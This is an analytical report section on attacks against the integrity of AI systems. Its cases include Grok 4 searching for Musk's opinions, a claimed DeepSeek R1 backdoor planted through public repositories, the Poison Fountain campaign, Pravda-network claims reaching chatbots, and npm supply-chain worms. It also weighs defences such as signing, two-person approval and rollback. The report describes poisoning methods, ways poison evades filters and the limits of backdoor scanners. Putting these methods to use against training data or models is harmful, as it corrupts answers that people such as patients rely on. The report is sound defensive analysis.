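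Days later, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reported reproducing this on the first attempt. When asked to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder (2025) found similar reports about abortion and US immigration.

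The Decoder reported that Grok's official instructions did not tell it to follow Musk's views, although investigators would suspect a deliberate instruction if they went by who benefits. xAI called Grok's searches for Musk's views unintended and attributed them to the model's knowledge of which company had made it. The company later said the searches had stopped. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* treated this as a different problem from Grok's earlier troubles.

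The behaviour is well established, because several people reproduced it and could read the search terms on their screens. xAI's explanation is plausible but harder to verify. One test would be to tell the model that another company made it, and see whether it then searched for that company's owner. If it still searched for Musk, its knowledge of its maker would be a poor explanation.

### Text planted on the web

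Experiments have studied poisoning through public web pages more closely than any other route, but real cases of it are the hardest to confirm. Banerjee and Aarne cite one case as proof that such attacks already happen. They write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories, and that the text let users get past the model's safeguards.

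Their source is an account co-written by Pliny, who had an interest in the attack having worked. The text may also have reached the model through web search, which DeepSeek's online chat service offers. If search was on, the model could have found Pliny's text while answering, without having learned from it in training. The planted text would then have acted as an instruction inside a retrieved document, and the weights would not have been poisoned.

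If search caused the behaviour, blocking a web page would fix it, but poisoned weights would require retraining. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can test for the cause by running the model offline and repeating the prompts. If the behaviour disappears, search was probably responsible.

If it remains, the model must have learned it in training, but perhaps not from Pliny. Similar text appears on many websites, and DeepSeek has not published the training data that would show which pages the model saw. Until someone rules out search and traces the source, the case is a plausible but unproven report of poisoning.

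Members of the Poison Fountain campaign, which began in January 2026, state on its website that they want to damage "machine intelligence systems", which they regard as a threat to humanity. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the campaign provides links that website owners can hide in their pages to lead AI companies' data-collecting programs to a practically endless supply of poisoned text. An anonymous member told the news site *The Register* that the text is program code with logic errors and other bugs, and that people at major US AI companies are taking part.

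All of these are the campaign's aims. When the campaign began, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many websites would join and whether companies could easily filter out the material. Even a large number of planted pages would not be evidence of success, because the pages must also get past filtering and make a trained model worse.

Souly's finding that 250 documents were enough probably does not apply to faulty code, which, like the false vaccine claims in Alber's experiment, has to compete with a vast amount of correct material. But a subtle bug would be harder for a filter to detect than Souly's gibberish.

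Even if a new model did write more bugs, the campaign might not be the cause, since programmers publish plenty of faulty code without trying to poison anything. A developer could check by training two small models on data that differs only in whether it includes the campaign's text, then counting the bugs in the code each one writes.

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. Both its intention and its effect are disputed. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. It attributed this to manipulation, saying the network flooded the web with text meant more for AI systems than for human readers.

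Later that year, researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* found such claims in only about 5% of the chatbot answers they collected. In their view, the chatbots referred to pro-Russian sites mainly because of data voids, which are subjects with very little reliable coverage. If no reliable source has written about a rumour, a chatbot that searches for it may find only the pages that spread it.

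The two teams asked different questions, so their percentages don't directly contradict each other. Their explanations are also partly compatible, since the network's operators may well want to influence chatbots and succeed mostly where reliable information is missing. But the explanations predict different results. If the false claims come from gaps in search results, publishing a few reliable articles should soon correct the answers. If the model learned the claims in training, they should still appear with search turned off, and new articles would make little difference until the next round of training.

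### Which incidents become public

In each case, people outside the company had heard about the problem or seen it before the company explained it publicly. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but issued its public statement in October, after the rumours had spread. xAI explained the May 2025 change after Grok had posted the results publicly, and Anthropic published its postmortem after weeks of complaints.

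A company that found a poisoned dataset and removed it before release would face no such pressure. Publishing the discovery might alarm customers, help the next attacker or provide evidence for a lawsuit. Some companies might still publish to warn others, but the public record probably underrepresents attacks that defenders stopped early.

The known incidents don't include attacks that nobody noticed, and the most carefully made attacks are the most likely to go unnoticed. Grok's replies about South Africa attracted attention because they were absurdly out of place, but an assistant that recommended one manufacturer's drug slightly too often would give nobody a reason to complain. The known incidents therefore can't show that attackers usually make obvious changes. They also can't show that tampering with prompts and code is more common than poisoning training data, because investigators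 have the best chance of finding the cause when it is in prompts or code.

The companies also decide what their explanations include. A company may prefer to blame a bug, which sounds less alarming than an intruder, or a rogue employee, which sounds better than a decision by management. Anthropic's postmortem is more persuasive than most because it contains dates, percentages and code that outside experts can examine.

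### How common is poisoning?

None of these accounts measures how often deployed models are poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne write that integrity attacks are "already happening in the wild", but even if the DeepSeek case they cite were confirmed, it would show only that one attack had succeeded.

Counting reported incidents would not produce a frequency either. The expected number of reports is

reports = attacks × share detected × share published.

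Published reports can't show how common attacks are, because nobody knows what share of attacks defenders detect or what share of those they publish. Suppose there are two reports. If defenders detect 80% of attacks and publish half of those, there were probably about five attacks. If they detect 10% and publish a fifth of those, there were probably about 100. Calculating a frequency also requires a total to divide by, such as the number of models in use, and companies do not report the fine-tuned models they run privately.

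A better approach would be to scan a random sample of models and correct the result for the scanner's mistakes:

poisoned share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Microsoft's scanner detected 88% of backdoors that produce a fixed reply. If a tool with that detection rate scanned 1,000 public models and flagged ten, the estimated share containing such a backdoor would depend almost entirely on the tool's false-alarm rate. The estimate would be about 1.1% with no false alarms, about 0.6% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and zero with a rate of 1%. Microsoft tested its scanner on 13 clean models, which is far too few to tell these rates apart.

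Inspecting the ten flagged models by hand could narrow this down, if the inspectors could recognise a planted behaviour. Even then, the result would cover only backdoors with a fixed reply. The survey would not detect false drug doses, which have no trigger for the scanner to find, and it would exclude models that outsiders cannot download.

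## Which traditional security practices carry over

An AI system consists of files, and people need accounts to change them, so most of the practices that protect a bank's records also protect a dataset, a checkpoint or a system prompt. These practices do little against poisoned web pages, because the people who write those pages never log in to the developer's systems. They also can't repair a model that has already learned false information, such as a wrong drug dose.

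### Fewer people with write access

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. Nurses need to ask the hospital's assistant questions, and the serving software needs to read the model's weights, but neither needs to change those weights. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* applies the same rule to training, so that only authorised staff can start or modify a training run.

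Attackers are much less likely to gain access to the drug list if fewer accounts can edit it. Suppose each staff account has an independent 1% chance of being taken over each year. If 200 accounts can edit the list, the probability that attackers get at least one of them in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With five such accounts, it is about 5%. The 1% is invented, but cutting the number of accounts helps at any realistic rate.

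*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the NSA and six partner agencies, favors basing access on more than a person's job. For example, a pharmacist might be able to edit the list only while on duty and using a hospital computer.

Least privilege protects weights, prompts, document stores and private training data, but it can't stop tampering by people who still have access. People can also have more access than anyone intended. For example, a ByteDance intern reportedly exploited a flaw in shared software to reach colleagues' models.

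### Passwords, security keys and machine tokens

Multi-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. An attacker can get around simple versions by luring someone to a fake login page and entering their code on the real one. Phishing-resistant versions use a device that signs a fresh challenge together with the website's address, so a response made for the fake site doesn't work on the real one.

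Two-factor authentication keeps someone who steals the pharmacist's password out of the drug list. It doesn't stop the pharmacist, who has both the password and the device, from tampering with the list. It also would not have stopped the employee who, according to xAI, changed Grok's prompt.

It also doesn't cover programs, which can't touch a security key. They log in with machine tokens, secret strings that work for anyone who holds them. After an attack on the npm registry in June 2026, GitHub cancelled all npm tokens that could publish packages and skip the second factor, according to Microsoft (2026). Developers can limit the damage from a stolen token by making tokens expire quickly and restricting each one to a single task.

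Security keys also don't protect against poisoned data on public websites, so the Poison Fountain campaign could continue unchanged even if every AI company adopted them.

Malicious software on an administrator's computer can act through the open session once the administrator has logged in. NSA therefore recommends a dedicated workstation for administrative access, in addition to multi-factor authentication. Keeping email and web browsing off that workstation reduces the chance of infection.

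RAND expects multi-factor authentication to significantly reduce unauthorised access, even when thieves have the password. This is reasonable given how the method works, but neither RAND nor NSA gives a figure for its effect on tampering with AI systems.

### Approval by two people

The NSA recommends two-person control over model weights, so that nobody can change them alone. Banerjee and Aarne want the same control over changes to datasets and data filters, and over deploying a new model. Before a launch, someone independent should confirm that the model going live is the checkpoint the company approved.

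How much two-person approval helps depends on how many bad changes the second person stops. Suppose 20 engineers can each replace the hospital supplier's model, and one engineer in 1,000 turns malicious in a given year. The chance that at least one of the 20 turns malicious that year is about 2%. If a colleague must approve each change and stops half of the bad ones, the risk of a bad change getting through falls to about 1%. If the colleague stops 99% of them, it falls to 0.02%.

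Reviewers can probably detect tampering with prompts at a high rate, because they can read the altered sentence. With weights, they can check who trained the model, whether it passed its tests and whether its hash matches the tested file. A backdoored checkpoint with good test scores would pass all three checks.

The software also has to enforce the approval rule. xAI already had a review process for Grok's prompt in May 2025, but an employee got around it. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

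### Logs and insider-threat programmes

A log records who changed what and when, but an intruder with enough access can edit it too. One remedy is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one. If someone alters Tuesday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one in Wednesday's. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the company also needs copies of the log on storage that doesn't allow overwriting.

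Logs may deter an employee who expects an investigation, but they don't prevent tampering. They identify the account that made a change but not the person who was using it. They are most useful to the hospital for finding out which version of the drug list was live on the night of the wrong answer.

Insider-threat programmes combine background checks, staff training and monitoring for unusual access. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing work on data filters among separate teams, so that one dishonest employee can't learn how to get poisoned data past every filter. They acknowledge that this separation slows the work, can make the filters worse and leaves a few people with all the knowledge.

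Insider attacks on AI systems are judged moderately likely, based on insiders' access and possible motives, because nobody has a reliable count of cases. Nobody has measured how many attacks insider-threat programmes prevent at AI companies either.

### Signing a dataset and a checkpoint

A digital signature shows which key holder approved the file, which a hash alone cannot do. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains how to sign models and says the same approach can extend to datasets.

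A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer. If a developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old tokenizer, and both signatures would still be valid. CoSAI instead recommends signing a manifest, a single list of every file's hash.

Suppose a supplier fine-tunes a model for our hospital on 10,000 medical questions and answers. The process could go like this:

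1. The employee who prepares the dataset calculates a hash for each file, writes the hashes into a manifest and signs it. NSA's 2025 data guidance says that whoever makes a later revision should sign that too. A corrected dose becomes a new entry, and the old one stays in the record.

2. Before training, software checks that the signature is valid and comes from someone who is allowed to approve datasets. It then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If the check fails, NSA advises stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

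3. As soon as training ends, the supplier signs a manifest for the finished checkpoint. CoSAI recommends signing early because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication. The signed statement can include the dataset's hash, which links the model to the data.

4. The hospital downloads the model and checks that the signature belongs to the supplier. It recalculates the hashes and rejects the model if a file is missing, altered or absent from the list.

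5. The serving software repeats the check just before it loads the weights.

Hashing a model takes little time. A model with 32 billion weights of two bytes each fills 64 gigabytes, and a computer that reads two gigabytes per second can hash it in about half a minute. For very large models, CoSAI suggests splitting the files and hashing the parts in parallel.

If someone changes a dose in the dataset after the first step, the second step catches it. If someone swaps the checkpoint after the third step, the hospital catches it. But if the dataset already contained a false dose when the employee signed it, every check still passes.

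Hash checks also can't detect tampering during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no trusted hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving a snapshot of the model at each step but expect this to need too much storage. For a run of 500,000 steps, snapshots of 64 gigabytes each would take 32 petabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps would take 32 terabytes, which is affordable.

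Even a complete set of snapshots doesn't show that each step was correct. To check that, an auditor would have to repeat the training and get the same numbers, but large training runs normally don't repeat exactly. Banerjee and Aarne list exactly repeatable training as a research topic.

CoSAI treats every signed statement as someone's claim, such as "this model has this hash, according to the supplier". The customer first decides whether to trust the supplier and then checks the signature. CoSAI also notes that a signature does not guarantee a model is accurate or robust.

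### What the Miasma signatures proved

Software can carry a valid signature and still be malicious. On 1 June 2026, the software company Red Hat learned that attackers had published validly signed versions of its npm packages containing a worm called Miasma. Microsoft counted more than 90 infected versions across 32 packages. When a programmer installed an infected version, the worm collected passwords and cloud keys and tried to spread through other packages the programmer maintained.

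These packages were ordinary web software, not AI models. But many developers keep datasets and checkpoints in cloud storage, and stolen cloud keys could give an attacker write access to both.

The infected packages had authentic provenance signatures. Provenance is the record of where a file came from, in this case a statement signed by the build service, which turns source code into a finished package. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the attackers took over a maintainer's account and put a counterfeit release process on temporary branches, which are side copies of the code. The build service ran that process and signed the resulting packages.

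Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) also attributes the attack to a compromised GitHub account. The bulletin, last updated on 3 June while the investigation was still open, doesn't explain how the attackers got into the account, so it is unclear whether better authentication would have stopped them.

The signatures correctly showed that the packages came from Red Hat's code repository through the approved build service, but they could not show that Red Hat's engineers had wanted to release that code. Similarly, if an intruder took over our supplier's training account and produced a poisoned checkpoint, the supplier's system could sign it, and it would then pass all the hospital's checks.

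Customers could have checked which branch the packages were built from, as well as whether the signature was valid. BoostSecurity reports that the attackers never touched the protection on the main branch. Provenance records can include the branch, so a customer who accepted only packages built from the main branch would probably have rejected these. Similarly, a hospital could require the record to list the dataset and training process specified in its contract.

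That check would not have caught an attack three weeks earlier on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attackers published 84 malicious package files, and the worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard, explains that malicious code entered storage shared by several builds, then reached the official build and stole its signing token. The provenance records still named the right repository, release process and branch.

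Level 2 of the SLSA standard shows which repository and build service a package came from, which stops an impostor from publishing under a similar name. Level 3 also requires the build service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing signing keys. npm's own provenance meets level 2. SLSA argues that level 3 would have blocked the TanStack attack, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Miasma, because even a perfectly isolated build would have followed the counterfeit release process.

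SLSA also suggests a simpler defence, which is to raise an alert when a failed build run publishes a package. Both runs that published the TanStack packages had ended in failure, so such an alert could have revealed the attack within minutes.

An independent group can also build the package from the same source code and compare the results. This works well for software that builds in minutes, but for a language model it would mean repeating weeks of training and getting identical weights.

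### Safer files and malware scanners

Model files in Pickle, an old and common Python format, can contain hidden code that runs when they are loaded. Safetensors, a newer format, stores weights without any code to run. NSA's 2024 guidance recommends inspecting imported models in a separate, secure environment and scanning them for malicious code before they reach the normal network.

These measures protect the hospital's computers, but they don't protect the nurse's patient if the model's weights have been altered to produce a wrong dose, because a safetensors file stores altered weights as accurately as correct ones. Scanners that look for backdoors in the weights have been much less reliable than malware scanners must be for routine use.

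Organisations have been slow to give up pickle, the riskier format. *PickleBall* (2025) studied popular models on Hugging Face up to March 2025 and found that pickle files were still common and their monthly downloads were rising. Many developers who had switched to safetensors also kept the pickle file.

One reason may be that switching causes trouble. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), developers reported frequent errors, compatibility problems and doubts about whether a converted model still behaved the same. Conversion also produces a new file with a new hash, so the original signature doesn't cover it. Whoever converts a model should verify the original first, then test the converted model and sign it.

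### Web pages that nobody can vouch for

File checks help with datasets that are lists of web addresses. According to NSA's 2025 guidance, buying enough expired addresses to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one collection of images. If the people who compile the list add a hash for each item, anyone who downloads the dataset later can discard items that have changed, but the hashes won't reveal poison that was already there when the list was compiled.

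Wikipedia has a different weakness in that it publishes copies of its pages at known times. An attacker can insert a false claim just before a copy is made, leaving editors little time to notice it. The NSA suggests copying pages in random order, or holding back edits until someone has reviewed them.

Ordinary web pages have no trusted original to hash, and honest authors often change their pages. The NSA proposes trusting a claim only if many websites agree on it. This makes an attack harder, but one operator can run many websites, as in the Pravda network. The rule could also remove correct information about a rare drug that only three pages mention.

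Developers can at least record each page's address and the time they collected it. Banerjee and Aarne would also record which model wrote each piece of machine-generated text, because a model can pass hidden habits to a copy of itself through harmless-looking data. Once a developer has found one bad page, these records make it much easier to find everything else from the same source, but they don't prevent poisoning.

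Filters have to be extremely accurate to make a difference. Banerjee and Aarne use Souly's finding that 250 poisoned documents can be enough, and assume these contain about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poison, an attacker has to plant about 287 million tokens to get 287,000 through. That is still only 0.00029% of the training text for a model with 5 trillion weights.

This calculation extends the 250-document result to a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly's team trained. It also assumes the filter misses poison at random. If an attacker found a style of writing that the filter never catches, 250 documents would be enough again. Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly testing whether a filter still removes known poison, to check that nobody has weakened it.

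### Why a poisoned model cannot be patched

A programmer could repair the hospital's old dose calculator by changing one number back, but deleting a poisoned web page after training doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that evaluators may find political bias easily, but developers struggle to trace it to particular training examples or remove it without making the model worse. Further training can suppress the obvious signs of bias while subtler ones persist.

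NSA's 2025 guidance recommends adding clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones, but only during training, because this can't repair a model that is already trained. Even then, the advice looks doubtful as a general rule. Souly's team later found that extra clean text hardly changed the number of poisoned documents an attack needed, and Clarke's team found a case in which clean data made a backdoor much stronger.

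The safest repair is to restore a version from before the corruption. NSA's 2024 guidance recommends automated rollback, with encrypted copies of each release and storage that nobody can alter. It advises keeping the encryption keys separate from the copies, so that one break-in doesn't give an intruder both.

Rollback depends on knowing when the corruption began. If the hospital keeps backups for 30 days and discovers the wrong dose after 90, every backup may contain it. Before restoring anything, the hospital must close the route the attacker used, or the same stolen password will work again. It also has to restore the software, system prompt and drug list that match the old model, since that model may not work properly with newer versions.

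Even revoking a stolen credential needs care. Microsoft found that the Miasma malware could plant a decoy token and delete the victim's personal files if that token was revoked. Disconnecting the infected computer and copying its files before revoking any tokens would reduce that risk.

If no clean version exists, the developer has to retrain. Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of the time involved:

| Where the poison entered | Training to repeat | Approximate time |
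|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning | 9 days |
| Halfway through pretraining | Second half of pretraining, then fine-tuning | 33 days |
| Start of pretraining | Everything | 56 days |

Pretraining alone would take about 1.2 million processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per hour, that is about $2.3 million, and the largest commercial models cost far more. The developer must also find and remove the poison before starting, or the new model will learn it too. Afterwards, every company that had fine-tuned the old model has to repeat its fine-tuning.

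The hospital can't wait 56 days for a correct dose. It could immediately stop the AI system from answering dose questions and direct staff to the pharmacy database.

### What the official guidance recommends

NSA's 2024 guidance is for organisations that run someone else's model on their own computers or in a private cloud. It excludes organisations that only use a service run by others, and it deals mostly with accounts, networks and model weights. NSA's 2025 guidance concentrates on data and adds signed revisions and a permanent record of changes.

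RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* arranges its advice by stage, from design to daily operation, and ranks the security measures at each stage by how much risk they might remove. RAND calculated the ranking by adding up weighted scores for the published threats each measure addresses.

Such a ranking favours measures that address many threats. A measure that addresses five threats, each with a weight of 1, would score 5 and rank above one that addresses a single threat with a weight of 4, even if that threat was the hospital's main concern. RAND acknowledges that an organisation's own risks may differ. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which contains these lists, also says it doesn't replace expert advice.

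RAND lists hashing and signing datasets as a measure against data poisoning. This helps against changes to a stored dataset, but not against poison already present when the developer collected the data.

Banerjee and Aarne divide defence into four approaches. Infrastructure security covers most of the practices described so far. Data auditing looks for poison in the training data, and model auditing looks for its effects in the finished model. The fourth, AI control, limits what the model can do in case it is compromised anyway.

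Control applies zero trust, an idea from network security that means checking every request, even those from inside the organisation. In our hospital, a simple program could compare each dose with a maximum from the pharmacy database and block an answer of 50 milligrams. Like the knowledge graph Alber's team built, this check would work whatever the cause of the error, as long as nobody tampered with the database. It wouldn't catch a wrong dose below the maximum.

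Governments have also begun to turn this advice into formal standards. Under the UK's voluntary 2025 code of practice for AI cyber security, developers should publish hashes for the model components they share. The European Union's AI Act requires measures against data and model poisoning in high-risk systems, where appropriate. In the US, the NSA refers readers to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary frameworks specifically for AI integrity.

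### Advice, evidence and adoption

These documents recommend practices, but none reports a trial comparing AI developers who adopted a practice with those who didn't. The case for hashes is still strong, because their security is based on mathematics and anyone can test them. Support for insider-threat programmes and two-person approval comes from experience in other fields, and their effectiveness depends on how well people carry them out.

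Banerjee and Aarne propose an exercise that could provide better evidence. Government teams would try to break into AI developers' systems, and private security firms would try to poison advanced models. If the organisers repeated the same attacks with and without a given defence, they could measure how many succeeded and how long the developer took to notice.

Data on adoption is nearly as scarce. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its own account in CoSAI's paper, which shows that signing is practical for a large publisher. Signatures only help if they are checked, though, and it's unclear from this account how many customers check them. Comparable figures for two-person approval or protected logs at AI developers don't seem to be public.

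Some of the hesitation probably comes from the burden on developers. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their recommended measures slow developers' work, and they call for research into less disruptive versions.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

Defenders probably start from a stronger position than attackers. A developer owns the training data and the weights, chooses who can change them, and can keep copies that an attacker can't reach. It can test a model for months before release. An outsider who poisons web pages has to guess which of them will survive filtering, and even a government's hackers risk exposure and retaliation.

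Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless consider integrity neglected and all four of their approaches seriously underdeveloped. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) concludes that traditional security measures alone are not enough for AI.

The claim of neglect needs some qualification. NSA's guidance and RAND's guide both recommend integrity checks throughout a system's life, and NVIDIA's signatures show that at least one large company has acted. Banerjee and Aarne also give no spending or adoption figures to show how large the gap is.

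But these two views mostly concern different things. Defenders have these advantages only if they prepared for an attack. A hospital that never saved a trusted hash can't compare the live file with it, and a developer that kept no early checkpoints has nothing to go back to. Tools for protecting files and accounts exist, but organisations may not use them. Even a careful developer lacks a reliable defence against poison that enters with public text, so the case for more research is much stronger there.

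The table rates each practice against five routes of attack. "Blocks" means the practice stops the usual form of the attack, "limits" means it stops some cases or reduces the harm, "traces" means it helps investigators afterwards, and "restores" means it helps with recovery. The ratings are judgements based on how each practice works, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Practice | Public web text | Supplier's data or model | Stored data and weights | Prompt and document store | Software packages |
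|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | None | None | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Phishing-resistant login | None | Limits, if the supplier uses it | Blocks stolen passwords | Blocks stolen passwords | Limits |
| Two-person approval | None | Limits | Limits | Blocks, if the software enforces it | Limits |
| Tamper-proof logs | None | None | Traces | Traces | Traces |
| Insider-threat programme | None | None | Limits | Limits | Limits |
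| Hashes and signatures | Limits, for listed datasets | Blocks changes after signing | Blocks changes after signing | Blocks changes after signing | Blocks changes after signing |
| Provenance records | Traces | Traces | Traces | Traces | Limits |
| Safe formats and malware scans | None | Limits hidden programs | None | None | Limits |
| Protected backups | Restores, if an older model is clean | Restores, if an older version is clean | Restores | Restores | Restores |
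| Independent checks on answers | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
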